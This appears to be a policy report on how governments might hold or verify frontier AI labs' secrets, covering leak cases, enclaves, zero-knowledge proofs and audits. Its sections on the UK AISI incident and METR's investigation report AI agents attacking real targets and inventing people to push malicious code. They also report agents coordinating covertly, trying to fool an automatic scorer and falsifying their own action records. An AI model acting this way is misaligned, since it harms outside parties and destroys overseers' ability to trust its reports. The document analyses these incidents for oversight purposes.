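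Another agency might also use the memo against the lab. CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls are both in the Commerce Department, and the Trade Secrets Act punishes unauthorised disclosure but not using a secret for enforcement. A weakness that a lab showed CAISI to get help could become evidence for an order like the one that took Fable offline. The 2015 law limits this for cyber-threat information, and the June 2026 framework may do so for covered models. For other information, a lab would need a promise in its own agreement. The EU's rule helps less here, since the AI Office collects information partly to enforce the AI Act.

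Most of these protections also can't undo the harm once a secret is out. Imprisoning an official does not make a published method secret again, and a court would struggle to work out what the method had been worth to a lab whose rivals now use it. A court order blocking the release is much more useful, but the lab can seek one only if it knows the release is coming. Agencies normally warn a company about a public-records request, but it gets no warning of a leak.

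## How do secrets leak from governments, and how often?

Governments have lost other people's secrets to foreign spies, criminals, contractors and their own staff. Labs only began sharing much with officials in about 2023, so most of the evidence comes from agencies that hold similar material about banks, taxpayers and chemical plants. Secrets can leak in six main ways, and each puts different lab knowledge at risk.

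| Route | What happens | Lab knowledge most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | An outsider breaks into a government computer | Stored files, such as reports on weak safeguards, and model weights if the agency has a copy |
| Insider | Someone with permission copies the material or handles it carelessly | Algorithmic secrets and accounts of incidents, which are short enough to copy or repeat |
| Contractor | A supplier's employee leaks, or a thief uses a supplier's password | Whatever the supplier's systems handle, such as test results and access to unprotected models |
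| Change of job | A tester joins a rival lab | Know-how, especially about which safeguards fail |
| Onward sharing | An agency passes a file to another agency | Capability results and incident reports, which many agencies want |
| Revealing findings | A reader works out a secret from a published result | Safeguard weaknesses, and the fact that something is possible |

### Break-ins

The best-known case is the theft from OPM, the federal personnel agency, which then ran most background checks. Rep. Wittman's office's *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015) reports the theft of personnel data on 4.2 million people in one incident and background-check records on 21.5 million in another, with some people affected by both. OPM first thought the hackers had taken 1.1 million people's fingerprints, but raised the figure to 5.6 million after finding archived records it had not yet analysed (OPM, 2015).

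The inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had warned since at least 2005 that the agency's systems were highly vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). In March 2014, OPM learned of one intruder and monitored them until late May. Meanwhile, another hacker logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor and went unnoticed for nearly a year.

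Background-check forms list relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose people to recruit or blackmail. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes the committee as writing that the damage to the intelligence community from the hack "will never be truly known". Lab employees who apply for a security clearance give the government the same kind of information.

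In 2016, hackers got into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They exploited a flaw in how it handled test filings, which companies submit to check that a document will go through. Some of these contained real earnings figures that the companies had not yet announced. The commission later alleged that traders used stolen files ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. It had patched the flaw in 2016, but learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the files. Early test scores for a new AI model could also be valuable to traders, because some AI labs belong to publicly traded companies, such as Google's owner, Alphabet.

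In 2024 an attacker broke into the cyber agency CISA through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in it. The break-in put at risk a database of chemical plants' security plans and weak points. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data, and the files were encrypted, but it warned the plants that someone might have seen their submissions. The programme that collected those submissions had covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Its legal authority had expired six months before the break-in, so the plants no longer had to report anything, but CISA still had their old reports.

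A 2025 case is closer to what a lab would fear. Hackers used an administrator's account to read email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks. The messages included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. According to press reports, the hackers had access to more than 100 officials' accounts for well over a year before the agency noticed in February 2025. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly reduced the information they sent the agency electronically. A lab whose secrets leaked might do the same, and unlike a bank, it could often refuse to share anything more.

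These cases are famous because they were bad, so they don't show how often an ordinary agency loses secrets. The White House budget office counted 32,211 security incidents at federal agencies in fiscal year 2023, a total that includes lost equipment and broken rules as well as attacks. Eleven counted as major. Most agencies therefore detected no major incident that year.

### Insiders, contractors and movers

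Charles Littlejohn worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the US tax agency. He gave Donald Trump's tax returns to The New York Times and data on thousands of the richest Americans to ProPublica, a news organisation. He used broad searches to hide whose records he wanted, then uploaded the files to a private website to avoid the agency's checks on large downloads. The agency eventually put the number of affected taxpayers at more than 400,000, most of them businesses. Littlejohn received a five-year prison sentence in January 2024, and two years later the Treasury cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen.

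Littlejohn was allowed to use the database, so a better password would not have stopped him. The agency could have limited how many records one contractor could open, or required a second person to approve a large search. Similar limits would suit an AI safety institute, where a tester working on one lab's filters rarely needs another lab's files.

Insiders can also leak secrets by accident. In 2025, CISA's acting director uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported the following January. None of the documents were classified, but a tester who pasted Anthropic's safeguard design into ChatGPT would be sending it to a competitor, OpenAI.

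People who change jobs can take documents as well as know-how. In 2014, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined Goldman Sachs, and a friend who still worked at the Fed passed on about 35 confidential documents. Goldman used some of them in its work for a bank that the examiner had once supervised. Goldman paid fines of $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. Conflict-of-interest rules for people who change jobs would not have been enough to prevent this leak, because it depended on someone who still worked at the Fed.

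When a government agency shares information with other agencies, people the original owner never considered can get access to it. In 2010, the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables. Manning could read them because the State Department had made them available to other agencies on a Defense Department network. The State Department cut off that access after the leak. A lab that sends an incident report to CAISI would have to ask who else might receive it, and an agency that needs the report might lose access to it because of someone else's leak.

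### Findings that reveal too much

Officials can also give away a secret in a document they have carefully checked. In August 1945, the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the atomic bomb project. A later edition left out a passage about a problem with the plutonium reactors. Soviet translators noticed the deletion, which suggested to them that the problem was important.

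A test report on an AI model carries a similar risk. An attacker who reads that disguised requests defeated a filter knows what to try, even if the report omits the requests. AI may also make it easier to fill in missing details. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published a test of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited published information, and discussed what that means for restricting access to such tools. Officials deciding what to leave out of a report face the same problem, because a description too vague for a human reader to use may be enough for a capable agent.

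### The AI safety institutes' record

There appear to be no public reports of a lab's secrets leaking through CAISI or UK AISI. That is mildly reassuring, but their record is short. UK AISI is three years old, and CAISI has had testing agreements for a little over two years. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of a leak every year, there would be about a 24% chance of no leaks in five combined years of work. The EU's AI Office has an even shorter record, since labs' duties under the AI Act began only in August 2025.

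A leak could also have gone unnoticed or unreported. Hackers read the bank regulator's email undetected for more than a year, and people might not recognise a stolen training method in a rival's product. An institute that discovered a theft would probably tell the lab, but both would have reasons not to tell the public.

Some less technical information about the labs' dealings with governments has become public, such as the pauses in cryptography research, though the anonymous sources for those reports could have worked for the labs.

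UK AISI had a serious security incident in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given AI agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and the labs' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

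AISI mentions no loss of lab secrets, and none of the agents attacked AISI's own systems. But the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the security team didn't notice until 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found out through general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour.

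An agent under test is a new kind of insider because it has permission to use a government computer and can send files out of it. The test machines were separate from the institute's other systems, so an agent there could not directly open labs' documents. But if an institute gave an agent such documents to help with its work, the same gap in monitoring could allow them to leak. UK AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Its frank account suggests that it would disclose other failures too, although this one would have been hard to hide because it involved outsiders on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

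### The labs' own leaks

A lab can lose secrets that it never shared with the government. The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a company that trains frontier models was committed by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was also founding an AI company in China, and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

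A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended the theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

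The judge also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This finding helped Ding against the espionage charges, but if a clumsy thief could take thousands of pages from Google over eleven months, a trained spy could probably do better.

Other cases suggest that Google is not unusual:

- In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, and the theft became widely known only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.
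- In September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a conference-room television. Police arrested one of its engineers, who faces a charge of trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company had no sign that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data.
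- In February 2026, prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's phones, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). The case has less to do with AI models but involves the same company's security.

Labs can also receive leaked secrets. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had recruited hundreds of Apple employees and encouraged them to reveal confidential information before they left. No court has decided the case. CTech compares it with that of Anthony Levandowski, who copied 9.7 gigabytes of files before leaving Google's self-driving car division in 2016.

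People can disagree about what counts as a leak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers reject that account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was faulted for how he communicated with the evaluator METR. A lab that treats candid talk with an evaluator as a leak will count more leaks, and its staff may share less.

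Experts have rated the labs' defences as weak. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) judged that no AI company met level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Two years later, in *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) still found "deep flaws" in the labs' security after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

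None of this proves that governments are safer. Far more people handle secrets at a lab than at an institute, so labs should expect more thefts even if their security is equally good. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per person with access, and neither side provides the figures. Companies and prosecutors publicise some thefts, but nobody publishes how many officials have seen a given lab secret.

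### A worked estimate

The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access to the secret. Suppose each person has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, independently of everyone else. The chance that none of *n* people leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If *p* is 0.5%, the risk is about 5% a year with ten people and about 39% with a hundred. The 0.5% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure.

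A lab should care most about how much sharing raises the risk of a leak. If ten researchers know about a new training method and the lab explains it to twenty officials, the yearly risk rises from 5% to 14%. If 500 employees know the method, the risk is already about 92%, and telling the twenty officials adds less than one percentage point. A lab therefore has a much stronger reason to withhold a closely held secret than something most of its staff can look up.

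The formula leaves out anything that exposes everyone's files at once. Suppose the people with access all keep their files on the same government server, which has a 3% chance of being broken into each year.

| People with access | Risk from individuals alone | Risk including the shared server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 41.2% |

With a hundred people, the server hardly changes the total risk, but with ten it accounts for a large part of it. No cut in staff can bring the total below 3%, so at that point securing the server or deleting the files helps more than cutting staff further. A file kept on the server for five years has a 14% chance of being there during a break-in, so the old chemical-plant reports should have worried their owners.

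People's failures can also be linked. One convincing fake email may fool several testers, and budget cuts may weaken supervision of them all. If the average risk per person stays the same, such links make a year with at least one leak less likely but a bad year worse. In the extreme case, a hundred people either all leak or all keep the secret. The yearly risk of a leak is then 0.5%, instead of 39% if they failed independently, but a single failure exposes everything they hold. An institute that tests several labs' models could lose all the labs' secrets at once, and linked failures make that outcome more likely.

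### Testing without holding the weights

If testers use a model only through an interface to the lab's computers, a thief who breaks into the government's systems can't copy the weights from there. In the worked example, the 3% risk from the shared server would still apply to the testers' notes but not to the weights.

A thief who stole a tester's login could use the model, which would be dangerous if the tester had a version without safeguards. But the lab could notice the unusual activity and cancel the login. UK AISI did something similar in July, when it disabled internal access to the most capable models after finding out what its agents had done. If the thief stole a copy of the model itself, no one could cut off access, and the thief could run it on their own computers for years and train away any safeguards.

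Interfaces do leak some information about models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover one complete layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. That layer was a tiny part of each model, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A thief could also train an imitation on a model's saved answers, but this would take a great many answers, and the lab can limit how many it sends.

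A tester also has fewer secrets to lose if the lab doesn't explain how it built the model. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers are not told how labs train their top models. If so, a break-in at the institute could not reveal those methods, but it could expose the testers' notes on how they got past each lab's safeguards. Until the lab fixes the flaws in those safeguards, a criminal may find the notes more useful than the training method, because the notes can be used without a supercomputer.

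## Can officials get an answer without receiving the secret?

Officials can get an answer without receiving the secret behind it by limiting what their testers see, running a test on a computer that neither side can look into, asking the lab for a mathematical proof, or relying on an intermediary.

### Grades of access

A tester's access can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights. More access supports firmer conclusions but exposes more secrets.

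| Access | What the tester can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What the model did on these questions, which is a minimum estimate of what it can do | The model's answers to the tester, and the tester's questions to the lab |
| Queries with internal signals or reasoning records | Some of the reasons for the behaviour, including whether the model suspected a test | Text that a rival could train on, and clues to how the safeguards work |
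| Full access to weights on the lab's premises | Whether the model has abilities that it normally hides, and whether a result repeats exactly | The model's design, to whoever visits |
| Transfer of weights | The same, using secret questions and without relying on the lab's computers | The whole model, to anyone who breaks into the government's systems |

When testers can only query a model, its failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. Testers also have to trust that the lab is running the model it named.

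Reasoning records can show how a model interpreted its task. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that many had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. A list of the agents' actions would not have shown that. But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, and labs guard these records because a rival could train models on them.

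Access to the weights lets a tester look inside the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several techniques that require this access, such as reading the model's internal activity or changing it while the model runs. In 2025, for example, Anthropic weakened the internal signal associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether the model would behave worse, and it misbehaved somewhat more often.

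Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just so the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. The Energy Department's laboratories have hosted frontier models on classified networks, but few testers have the necessary facilities or trust.

### The double secrecy problem

A lab will rarely release its weights, and a government often can't release its test questions, some of which are classified. Even an unclassified question loses value once the lab has seen it, because the lab may train on it, deliberately or by accident. A 2024 study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of such contamination in about half of the 31 models it examined.

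*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, until recently, one side had to reveal its secrets to the other. A lab can promise not to record a tester's questions, but the tester can't easily check whether it did. The nuclear-weapons filter didn't have this problem because it used a list that engineers were allowed to read, but many tests depend on the exact question.

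### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can read, even if one of them owns the machine. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. A test in the system that Trask and colleagues built works roughly like this:

1. The lab and the tester agree on a test. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of input, so that both can write working code.
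2. One side rents a suitable server and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but can't see inside.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip has. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The lab sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted. Each also sends the code it wants to run. Either side can black out secret parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
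5. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the model on the questions and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. It tested GPT-2, a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, on five rows from a public set of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computers ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the test. The pilot protected no real secrets, and the outside researcher could see the model's whole design.

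OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 pilot with real secrets on both sides, in which two organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used unreleased questions from the benchmark developer MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

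Flash Lite is a small, cheap member of a 2025 model family, though Google calls it "frontier class". AVERI's test ran on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google doesn't publish the model's size, but the chip could hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%. They don't give a price for the whole exercise, but they think the main burden is now the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code.

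The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. An enclave protects them only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's own service checked the attestation. AVERI also knew it could not inspect all the code that runs Gemini, because some of it was proprietary, and accepted the arrangement.

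Physical access to the server is another weakness. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. A cloud provider can open any server it owns. A government could reduce this risk by running the enclave in a data centre that belongs to neither side, but the lab would need to trust whoever runs the building.

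The arrangement also hides the model's answers from the lab. That keeps the test reusable, but Google can't learn from it what to fix. OpenAI was able to repair its safeguards in 2025 because UK AISI described each successful attack in detail. An institute could measure a model in an enclave first, then show the lab the failures it is willing to reveal.

Frontier models need many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill at least 13 H100s. The links between the chips would need encryption, and the timing of their messages could still reveal something about the model. Harder tests would also require putting more than a list of questions inside the sealed system. UK AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, would need the whole simulated network there too. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of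 test data. This could bring the method closer to regular government use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the lab first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the lab to one set of weights without revealing them. The lab can then include with each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

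An official could use these proofs to confirm that the model CAISI tested in May is the one customers get in June. A lab could also prove its model's score on a public test. But a proof can't show that the test was good or that the model is safe. It also solves only half of the double secrecy problem, because the lab has to run the model itself and so sees the questions.

Proofs are getting much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but a single zkLLM proof can cover many tokens.

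*Sable* (2026) compares zkLLM and FlashProve more fairly, by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters the model uses for each token. By this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second and FlashProve took 0.56, which makes FlashProve about 54 times faster, though it also ran on newer hardware. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. At that speed, one chip needs about ten seconds to prove 1,024 tokens. Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

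Frontier tests involve far more text. UK AISI let Mythos generate up to 100 million tokens in its hacking tests. At FlashProve's reported speed, one chip would need about 11 days to prove a Maverick run of that length, and longer in practice because the work per token grows with the length of the text. A lab could divide the work among many chips, so it could perhaps prove one important test, but proving every answer to every customer would take far too much computation.

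FlashProve also doesn't prove exactly what a lab runs. It proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while labs run models that round decimals (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The two versions can produce different answers, so an honest lab may be unable to prove an answer it gave.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random samples of the real calculation instead. In one configuration, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. At the default settings, a lab could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require about 6.6 times as much proving work.

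Officials might also want proof of how a lab trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, and proving a 512-token check on the largest took about 131 seconds. Creating the commitment took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, so at the same rate a trillion-parameter model would need about a day and a half. That would be manageable, but frontier training runs process trillions of tokens, so officials could realistically check only a tiny sample.

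Someone who already has the weights can instead run the same questions again and compare the answers, which takes much less computation. According to Song, this works well if the checker also has the full prompt and the random numbers the model used. Outside the lab, only an intermediary is likely to get all of these.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Anthropic had METR, an independent evaluator, review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's written and spoken questions. METR had to work much faster after the attack on Hugging Face, which it describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

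Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI supplied the data. The investigators could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

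For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted in their draft reports that the transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back with a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that the final set of roughly 1,300 transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An outside reader of the first draft could not have asked for the missing records so easily.

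According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. But after investigating, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and went further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR investigated neither.

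The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had misled them.

OpenAI had the final say over what non-public information METR could publish, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report METR gave OpenAI. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text didn't acknowledge, and it reported no such cuts. This protection is useful because readers can learn whether to rely on the conclusions without learning what was cut.

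METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Contact with METR later became an issue in a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. The Decoder reported that, even before this investigation, METR had wanted a more regular process in which labs would log such incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the lab's findings.

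### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

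The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

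The companies hire the auditors, so they will presumably pay them too. It is less clear who will see the reports. If only a company's directors do, the audits could help the board understand what the company's engineers know, but they wouldn't help the government. If officials see only a one-page opinion, the auditor's quality matters a lot, because officials can't check the evidence behind the opinion.

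An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

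Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat checks would be harder at a lab. But the companies in the accord could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists proposed federally funded research centres as assessors. Using them would avoid company money altogether, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

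### Questions nobody thought to ask

All of these methods answer only the questions someone thought to ask. In an enclave, both sides approve the code in advance, so a tester who notices something odd has to write new code and get it approved. A zero-knowledge proof covers one exact mathematical statement. An auditor works from a standard, and METR worked from its seven questions.

Before July 2026, an official could have used an enclave to ask whether one of OpenAI's agents could break into a server, and might have received an accurate answer. But the official probably wouldn't have asked whether agents in separate test environments could find each other through a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of agents found each other this way, then worked together for days.

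Officials also learn little from these methods about what to ask next. METR's investigators learned by following leads and correcting their own mistakes. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, and realised only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An official who reads their report will know to look for message boards, but the next failure may look quite different.

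A government could gain some of this experience by putting one of its own testers on an intermediary's team. But the tester would then see many of the secrets the intermediary was supposed to keep from the government, and the lab would have to decide whether it trusted that person as much as it trusted METR.

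## What happens when one government passes the knowledge to another?

Most frontier labs are American, but the best-funded public body that tests their models is British. Most other countries have no early access to the models, though their banks and hospitals face the same hackers. A government without early access can test a model once it is on sale, study models that anyone can download, or hope that officials in London or Washington pass on what they know.

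The EU can make legal demands of the labs, but they are reluctant to give its AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Smaller countries have less to bargain with, and RUSI expects some to rely more on open models, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

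### The dispute over British early access

Britain learned how dependent it was in June 2026, when US export controls cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The controls ended for everyone on 30 June. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

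In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a powerful new model. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

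On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both labs not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, as Axios reported at the time.

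The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the original request an order and says the reversal restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A more cautious Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says only that developers can now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. The labs still decide whether to do so, and no law or treaty stops the White House from making the same request again.

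UK AISI certainly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was a significant loss, because Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two fields in which UK AISI has done much of its testing. It may also have missed the chance to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to those three models, but other reports don't. UK AISI could have tested the public versions from launch day, but it would still have needed the labs' help to test the models without safeguards.

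### The two governments' reasons

A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted American systems secured before the labs shared their models with partners. The official added that the labs are American companies and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). The claim about past policy is hard to check. UK AISI published its results on the first Mythos model in April, a week before reports that CAISI was testing it, but those dates don't show which of them had the model first.

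The request fits the June 2026 order, which puts the US government up to 30 days ahead of "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, it could lose a month of testing while the launch date stays the same.

A short American head start makes sense for a model that can find flaws in US government systems, since officials would want to fix the flaws before more people could look for them. Washington also had some reason to worry about British controls, because in July AI agents that UK AISI was testing had attacked real people and organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters story, mentions recent incidents as background to the request, but not as a reason the White House gave.

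But withholding a model from British testers does little to protect it if a hostile state can steal it from the lab. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to prevent such theft.

Narayan lobbied in private, but official statements suggest Britain's case. Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI works with companies to make models safer. There is good evidence for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute with finding several flaws in their products. A delay to British testing could therefore leave American products less secure. Britain also has its own networks to defend. Butcher cites reports that the heads of its three main intelligence agencies had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure.

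The two governments still disagree about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, while President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

### The international network

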